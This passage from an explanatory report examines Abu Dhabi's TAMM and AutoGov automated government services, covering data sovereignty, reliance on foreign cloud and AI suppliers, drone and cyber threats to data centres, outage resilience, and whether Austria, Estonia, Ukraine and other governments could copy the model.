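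The operator matters because an administrator can usually copy data or shut a system down. Core42 is an Abu Dhabi company, which is an advantage, but Microsoft supplies Azure's updates and its engineers may have to help with difficult faults. Core42 could refuse the updates, though its cloud would gradually become less secure. It would be safer for local staff to test each update and approve every visit by an outside engineer.

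Abu Dhabi's control is weakest where foreign law applies, because Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies. The 2018 US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", even when the data are stored abroad. Whether Microsoft controls the records in Core42's cloud depends on who holds the encryption keys and who operates the cloud. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to the American authorities without France's approval. He added that this had never happened.

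A company owned and run entirely in Abu Dhabi would protect records from an American court, but it would have to obey the emirate's own authorities. A sovereign cloud therefore gives little protection to residents who worry about the UAE government seeing their records.

### How dependent Abu Dhabi is

Critics can point to how much the government buys from Microsoft. The Department of Government Enablement says it works with the company on cloud infrastructure, cybersecurity operations, AI services and office software. Each purchase may have been sensible on its own, but together they mean a dispute with Microsoft could affect officials' email, the records they work on and the team watching for intruders.

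Suppliers sometimes withdraw services from government customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The decision showed that a foreign company can enforce its own terms on a state, even a close ally of the United States.

The American government also has influence through its control of chip exports. Since 2023 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE, and in November 2025 it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most powerful processors. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips and other technology. Abu Dhabi's access to computers therefore depends partly on limiting its choice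 of other partners, and a future American president could ask for further concessions.

The chips already in the UAE would still work if a new licence were refused, so existing services could continue for years, but new ones would have to compete for limited computing power. Basic renewals would be least affected, because fixed rules can run on ordinary processors. By TAMM's own figures, only about 0.3% of transactions were AI-assisted, so the government could still register cars without its language models, as long as the cloud kept working.

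AI companies also replace their models often, and will probably do so several times during the five-year agreement. Suppose the food authority has tested a model on 2,000 old applications and OpenAI then retires it. Officials would have to run the tests again, and might find that the replacement reads Arabic certificates better but assesses packaging differently. They could delay the change only as long as OpenAI kept the old model available. If OpenAI raised its prices, they would have to pay more or retest everything with another supplier.

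Supporters reasonably reply that Abu Dhabi has more alternatives than most governments. It can use Jais or Falcon, and OpenAI cannot take back an open-weight model the government has downloaded. A local model may be weaker at complicated reasoning but good enough to copy a date from a certificate. Switching would be much easier if the government owned the structured version of its rules and kept it separate from instructions written for OpenAI's models.

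Having several suppliers helps only if one can replace another. Core42's cloud depends on Azure, so the two are not alternatives. If a service needs three suppliers at once, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, it will be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with nine hours for a single supplier. If there were instead two such suppliers that could each run the whole service, both would be down together for only about half a minute a year. Two clouds in the same building would lose most of this benefit, because one fire could destroy both.

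Mikko Lavanti, a regional president at the network company Nokia, made a similar point at GITEX in December 2026. "In this current geopolitical situation, I think it's wise to have options," he said, according to Pereira, and he recommended spreading computing over several locations. Nokia sells the equipment that would connect those locations, but the war with Iran had already shown that the advice is sound.

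### Drone strikes on data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two UAE data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to businesses and governments worldwide. Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used against the fires did further damage. It described the early disruption as localised and limited. The damage impaired services that businesses, banks and government entities relied on, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

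AWS divides its UAE region into three zones, separate sites designed so that one can fail without stopping the others. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of those zones, or only in Bahrain, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) also covered the announcement. AWS has not disclosed how many customers lost data. Most affected customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or by copying what they could still reach, but CircleID reported that repairs in the UAE would take months more.

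Nothing links these buildings to TAMM, which has used Microsoft's cloud. There appears to be no news report of a TAMM outage. This fits Al Askar's claim of zero downtime, but it is weaker evidence in a country with so little independent media.

The strikes exposed a conflict between two of the government's aims, shielding data from foreign courts and protecting it from attack. Keeping every record inside the UAE helps with the first but leaves all the copies within range of the same drones. Estonia keeps backups of important state registers in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg where they remain under Estonian control. Abu Dhabi could similarly store encrypted copies abroad and keep the keys at home. Health records would be harder to move because federal law restricts sending them out of the country.

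Emirati officials are considering ways to spread out and protect the UAE's data centres. They had planned a single 26-square-kilometre AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of computing, but Reuters' sources said it will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Some may be underground, and those with the most sensitive data could be inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

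The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt project near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will be able to connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced AI models. If agencies come to rely on it, they will need somewhere else to run those models during an attack.

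### Cyberattacks

Attackers can also destroy records remotely. In August 2026 the UAE's Cyber Security Council said it had stopped attacks on aviation, energy and education before they affected services (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UAE Says it Thwarted Cyber Attacks Targeting Energy, Aviation Sectors*, 2026). In November its head, Mohammed Al Kuwaiti, said that attempts to use wipers, programs that erase data, against power, water, education and health systems had also failed. He named Iran and networks linked to its Revolutionary Guards as particular threats (Ali, *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure*, 2026).

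One attack seems to have got further. In September Al Kuwaiti said a hacker had broken into a private company supporting a government sector and reached its systems and data, according to *مخترق يتصل برئيس "الأمن السيبراني" ويطلب 5 ملايين دولار* (Khalil, 2026). The hacker phoned Al Kuwaiti and asked for $5 million. The next day the same newspaper, Emarat Al Youm, reported that defenders had fully repelled what appears to be the same attack, which it described as an attempt to destroy data. Both accounts could be true if the hacker got in but failed to erase anything. Neither account links the attack to TAMM, but TAMM works with more than 90 public and private partners, and an intruder could target the one with the weakest defences.

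Al Kuwaiti also said that the country had blocked more than 640,000 attacks in one day. Such totals are a poor measure of the danger because they normally include automated attempts that any competent system rejects, and one successful wiper could do more harm than all of them.

Al Askar told Al Bayan that outside teams of ethical hackers, hired to look for weaknesses, had tried and failed to break into TAMM. The platform's own staff also simulate attacks continuously. These are good precautions, but TAMM's quick switch to a standby system wouldn't necessarily protect it from a wiper, because a standby that copies every change immediately also copies deletions. The government also needs older backups that an intruder can't reach from the main system.

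### If the app stops working

A short failure should do little harm. The federal interior ministry planned to take its app offline from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. on 27 September 2026 and asked users to finish urgent business at other times, according to *UAE Ministry of Interior app to be temporarily unavailable on Sunday* (Vasundharadevi, 2026). Few people need to renew anything during those hours.

A failure lasting several days would be harder to manage because so many services depend on one app. At 49,000 transactions a day, a three-day failure would delay nearly 150,000. Handling one day's transactions at service centres would occupy about 1,000 officials for a full day if each transaction took ten minutes. The centres might not be able to help, since their staff probably use many of the same records. Hospitals should keep enough information locally to treat patients when they can't reach Malaffi.

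AutoGov's users might not notice the failure. DGE could protect them by starting each renewal at least 30 days before the deadline, which would leave time to recover from most failures. It could also automatically extend any deadline that falls during a long failure. As a drill, it could switch off the main system on a quiet night and publish how long each service took to return.

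## Whether other governments can copy it

Abu Dhabi is now offering TAMM to other governments through a new company, TAMM Global, which DGE announced in October 2026. TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to take government AI platform worldwide* (2026) describes TAMM Global as a private technology company and says the platform will be available abroad for the first time. There appears to be no public report yet of a government signing a contract, so the best evidence on whether other governments can copy the model comes from countries that automated services on their own.

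### What TAMM Global sells

Customers would license TAMM's technical design, along with the methods and expertise that Abu Dhabi used to build and run it, according to DGE's announcement in Al Bayan. They would also get ready-made government services to adapt to their own laws. The main selling point is speed, since a government could skip some stages of building a platform.

A government that licensed the car renewal service would still need the records and connections that AutoGov relies on. 24.ae credits TAMM's progress partly to such groundwork, including a digital identity and a single data network. DGE's announcement dates TAMM to 2005, presumably counting earlier government websites, although the unified platform opened only in 2018. A government without this groundwork should expect years of work, whatever software it chooses.

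TAMM Global's ownership is unclear. The announcement describes it as an independent private company, but a law established it, and 24.ae places it under DGE. Neither source names a shareholder. The state may well own the company, which would make it private only in its legal form. 24.ae says this form will help it sign contracts quickly and share costs and profits with investors. A foreign government would want to know whether officials in Abu Dhabi could give orders to the company maintaining its public services.

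The founding law also lets TAMM Global operate TAMM itself and own the related intellectual property, so the export company could end up running the app in Abu Dhabi too. Residents would then have the same question as foreign customers about who is responsible for their data, because the UAE's data protection law is unclear on state-owned companies.

DGE's announcement mentions a 30% cut in the cost of delivering services but gives no starting figure. Before signing, a prospective customer is in a good position to ask for more data, such as AutoGov's error rate and number of users. It could also insist on hosting the system locally and keeping the right to run it after the contract ends.

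Free alternatives exist for parts of the system. Estonia's X-Road, software that lets government databases exchange records securely, is open source, so anyone may use and modify the code. Ukraine published much of the code for its government app, Diia, in 2024. TAMM Global will have to persuade governments that its finished services and practical help are worth paying for.

### Automatic services in three democracies

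Stanciuc doubts that any democracy could copy Abu Dhabi's model, but when AutoGov launched, Austria had already been paying a benefit for a decade without requiring an application.

Austria's automatic family allowance began in May 2015, after parliament changed the family benefits law. When a child is born in the country, the registry office records the birth and sends the data to the tax authority, which uses software to check whether the family qualifies. If everything is in order, the authority informs the parents by letter and starts paying. If something is missing, such as a bank account number, it requests it by letter. Austria had about 77,000 births in 2024, but not all of these families could use the fully automatic route, because it requires complete records.

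Small gaps in the records add up. Suppose a payment needs five facts, and each is available for 95% of families. If the gaps are independent, all five are available for only 77% of families (0.95⁵), and the rest still need some contact with an official.

Estonia introduced automatic offers of family benefits in 2019, also by changing the law. After parents register a birth, the Social Insurance Board works out what they can receive and sends them an offer. They log in, check it and accept. This takes a few minutes more than the Austrian method but lets parents correct a mistake before they are paid. The service handles few cases, since Estonia had fewer than 10,000 births in 2024.

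Ukraine's Diia is closer to TAMM. It opened in February 2020 and has more than 20 million users. In September 2025 the government added Diia.AI, an assistant that can provide a service within a conversation instead of only explaining how to apply. It launched with one service, an income certificate, which the assistant requests from the tax records when a user asks for it. This was a cautious choice, because an error in a certificate does less harm than a wrongly cancelled benefit.

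| Service | Began | What starts it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria's family allowance | 2015 | A registered birth | Usually nothing |
| Estonia's family benefits | 2019 | A registered birth | Accepts an offer |
| Ukraine's Diia.AI | 2025 | A request in a chat | Asks for the document |
| Abu Dhabi's AutoGov | 2025 | An approaching deadline | Gives consent in advance |

Only the Austrian service normally requires nothing at all from the person. Fixed rules are enough for the benefits in Austria and Estonia.

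These examples show that democracies can automate individual services, but they are weaker evidence that democracies can do it across a whole government. Diia offers far fewer services than TAMM's 1,200, and a child benefit involves only a few offices. Paying that benefit automatically probably saves most families only a form, because they would have claimed such a well-known benefit anyway. Automatic payment could do more good for benefits that people often miss.

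### Making departments cooperate

Any government could try Ruba Al Hassan's method of agreeing on a shared goal before departments negotiate. But Abu Dhabi's departments also know that DGE can penalise them, and Rashid partly credits years of earlier integration. Al Hassan's account doesn't show how many departments joined because the goal persuaded them and how many joined because refusing seemed pointless.

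Parliaments can also compel departments. Estonian law requires state databases to exchange data through X-Road and forbids agencies from setting up separate databases to collect the same information. X-Road has been running since 2001, under more than ten governments. Ukraine relied more on political rank. It created a digital ministry in 2019, made its minister a deputy prime minister, and appointed an official in each ministry to lead its digital work.

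Germany is better evidence for the monarchy argument. A 2017 law required federal, state and local governments to put 575 groups of services online by the end of 2022, and they missed the deadline by a wide margin. The law set no penalty for failing. Much of the work fell to 16 states and around 11,000 municipalities, many with their own software, which a German chancellor can't simply order them to replace.

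However, Germany's difficulty has as much to do with federalism as with elections. Estonia is also a democracy, but it has a strong central government, and its departments had much less room to act independently. Even Abu Dhabi's authority isn't absolute in practice, since the Executive Council can exempt entities from DGE's rules. Publishing those exemptions would help foreign governments see where compulsion failed or would have done harm.

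Estonia took 18 years to get from X-Road to automatic family benefits. Abu Dhabi took 20 years to get from TAMM to AutoGov if TAMM began in 2005, or seven if it began in 2018, so it is unclear whether Abu Dhabi was faster.

### Money and population

Ukraine built an app for millions of people with help from American and European donors, even though its economy produces only around $5,000 per person a year, about a fifteenth of S&P's figure for Abu Dhabi. A government can therefore start without great wealth, but it will need a large budget if it wants Abu Dhabi's cloud capacity, AI models and staff training all at once.

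If Austria spent as much per person as Abu Dhabi's strategy does, a little under $290 a year, the total for its 9.2 million people would be about $2.7 billion. Members of parliament would ask for a breakdown of the spending, which DGE has not published for Abu Dhabi's strategy. Automating a single benefit or renewal should cost a tiny fraction of the $2.7 billion.

A small population is less of an advantage than it seems, because once the software works, checking a million registrations is not much harder than checking a thousand. The main expense is connecting offices that keep records differently, so the number of offices matters more than the number of people. Abu Dhabi has about three times Estonia's population but has to coordinate only 40-odd government entities. A large country with centralised records could find the plan easier to copy than a smaller one with hundreds of independent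 local registries.

### Sharing data within legal limits

Abu Dhabi's legal freedom is harder to copy. The UAE's main data protection law exempts government entities, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers governments, including those of Austria and Estonia. Agencies in those countries need a legal basis for each use of personal data, and an independent authority can investigate them.

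Romania's tax authority passed people's income data to the health insurance fund, and Smaranda Bara and other Romanians challenged this in court. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that public bodies could not transfer and process such data without informing those people. European governments can still build automatic services under such rules, but they have to explain what they are sharing and may need a new law for each purpose. For example, a minister who wanted to add traffic fines to the Austrian family allowance system would have to justify the change publicly.

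Technical design can also limit misuse. TAMM uses one identity for everything, whereas Austria gives each resident a different identifier for each area of government, such as taxes or health. Software creates these identifiers by combining the resident's source number with a code for the area and applying a one-way function, a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. Someone who obtains a tax file therefore can't use its identifier to find the same person's health file. Many Austrian offices also record social insurance numbers, which weakens the separation. Still, the family allowance shows that a government can share the facts a service needs without making every record easy to link.

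Estonians can check online which agencies have looked at their data in many state databases. They can also close their health records to doctors, which Malaffi's rules don't clearly allow patients in Abu Dhabi to do. Ukraine's protections are weaker than the EU's, because its human rights ombudsman supervises data protection alongside many other duties. But the country's Diia app displays information from existing registers instead of keeping a central copy, so there is less in the app's systems for an intruder to steal.

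Austria has another safeguard that Abu Dhabi could adopt. Since 2017 its tax office has automatically sent refunds to many employees who have not filed a return, but only when it calculates that it owes them money. Employees who think they are owed more can still file a return for up to five years. The automated system therefore can't present people with unexpected debts like those that caused so much harm in Australia.

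### Whether the public would accept it

Automatic services don't seem to need trust as high as the 86% that Edelman found in the UAE. In the OECD's 2023 survey, 39% of people across its member countries reported high or moderately high trust in their national government, and Estonia was close to that average. The OECD and Edelman ask different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Estonians clearly use digital services without much trust in whoever is in power. They can check how officials use their data and vote the government out of office.

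People may accept an automatic payment and still reject a large database. In 2013, England's health service began a scheme called care.data to collect patient records from family doctors for planning and research. Patients complained that the health service had not explained the scheme properly, and more than a million opted out of sharing their data. The government closed it in 2016. Malaffi, Abu Dhabi's health records exchange, goes further in some ways because patients must participate. A democracy that tried to introduce the same policy would probably face similar opposition unless it gave patients a clear way to opt out.

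Because of such resistance, researchers lost data that could have improved treatment, and doctors elsewhere still couldn't read English patients' records. But the protests also forced officials to explain who would receive the records, which they should have done at the start.

### Dubai and the federal assistant

Central authority may not be enough to reproduce TAMM, even within the UAE. Dubai also has a hereditary ruler and considerable wealth, and its population is similar to Abu Dhabi's. Yet its app, DubaiNow, offers 380 services, compared with more than 1,200 on TAMM, according to a photo caption in Bin Bishr's article. Some of the gap may reflect differences in how the two governments count services, and TAMM includes some private ones.

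Dubai's transport authority offered automatic car registration in 2018, seven years before Abu Dhabi's AutoGov. Abu Dhabi could have copied the idea much sooner but didn't, even though the two governments are politically similar.

Dubai now wants an AI-native government too. Menon reports in *Dubai brings 50-plus entities together at GITEX 2026 to showcase AI vision* that it aims to predict what people need and make procedures less visible, with AI agents coordinating much of the work. Abu Dhabi describes its plan in very similar terms. Dubai's announcement sets out an ambition but gives no budget or results, so it doesn't yet show that the system has spread along with the idea.

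Mira, a federal AI assistant unveiled in November 2026 and reportedly due in March 2027, could be a better test. To handle everyday tasks across the country, it would need records from all seven emirates and from federal ministries. The emirates already share a digital identity, UAE Pass, which solves one of the hardest problems. Abu Dhabi should be the easiest to connect, because its ruler is also the country's president. If Mira could also renew documents in Dubai and Sharjah, that would show that the approach can work across separate governments, but not that it works where departments, courts or voters can block it.

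### What another government could take

Other governments can copy several parts of the plan without being monarchies, though each part takes time and cooperation. Countries have already copied shared data standards from one another. Finland adopted Estonia's X-Road, and Ukraine built a similar data exchange with Estonian help. Ukraine also offers many services in one app, Diia. Automatic renewal with the user's consent should be the easiest part of AutoGov to copy, since New South Wales already renews some pensioners' car registrations automatically.

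Compulsory participation is harder to copy, particularly where local governments have their own powers or patients can refuse to share their records. A government outside the EU could weaken its privacy law to make sharing easier, but it would then have the same problem Abu Dhabi's critics complain about. Austria's experience suggests weakening the law isn't necessary, at least for a service that has a clear purpose and needs only a few facts.

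A country interested in AutoGov could start by automatically renewing car registrations for owners who ask for it, with a spending limit and a warning before each payment. This would not need a language model or a $3.5 billion budget. The government could measure errors and late renewals for a year before deciding whether to automate anything else.
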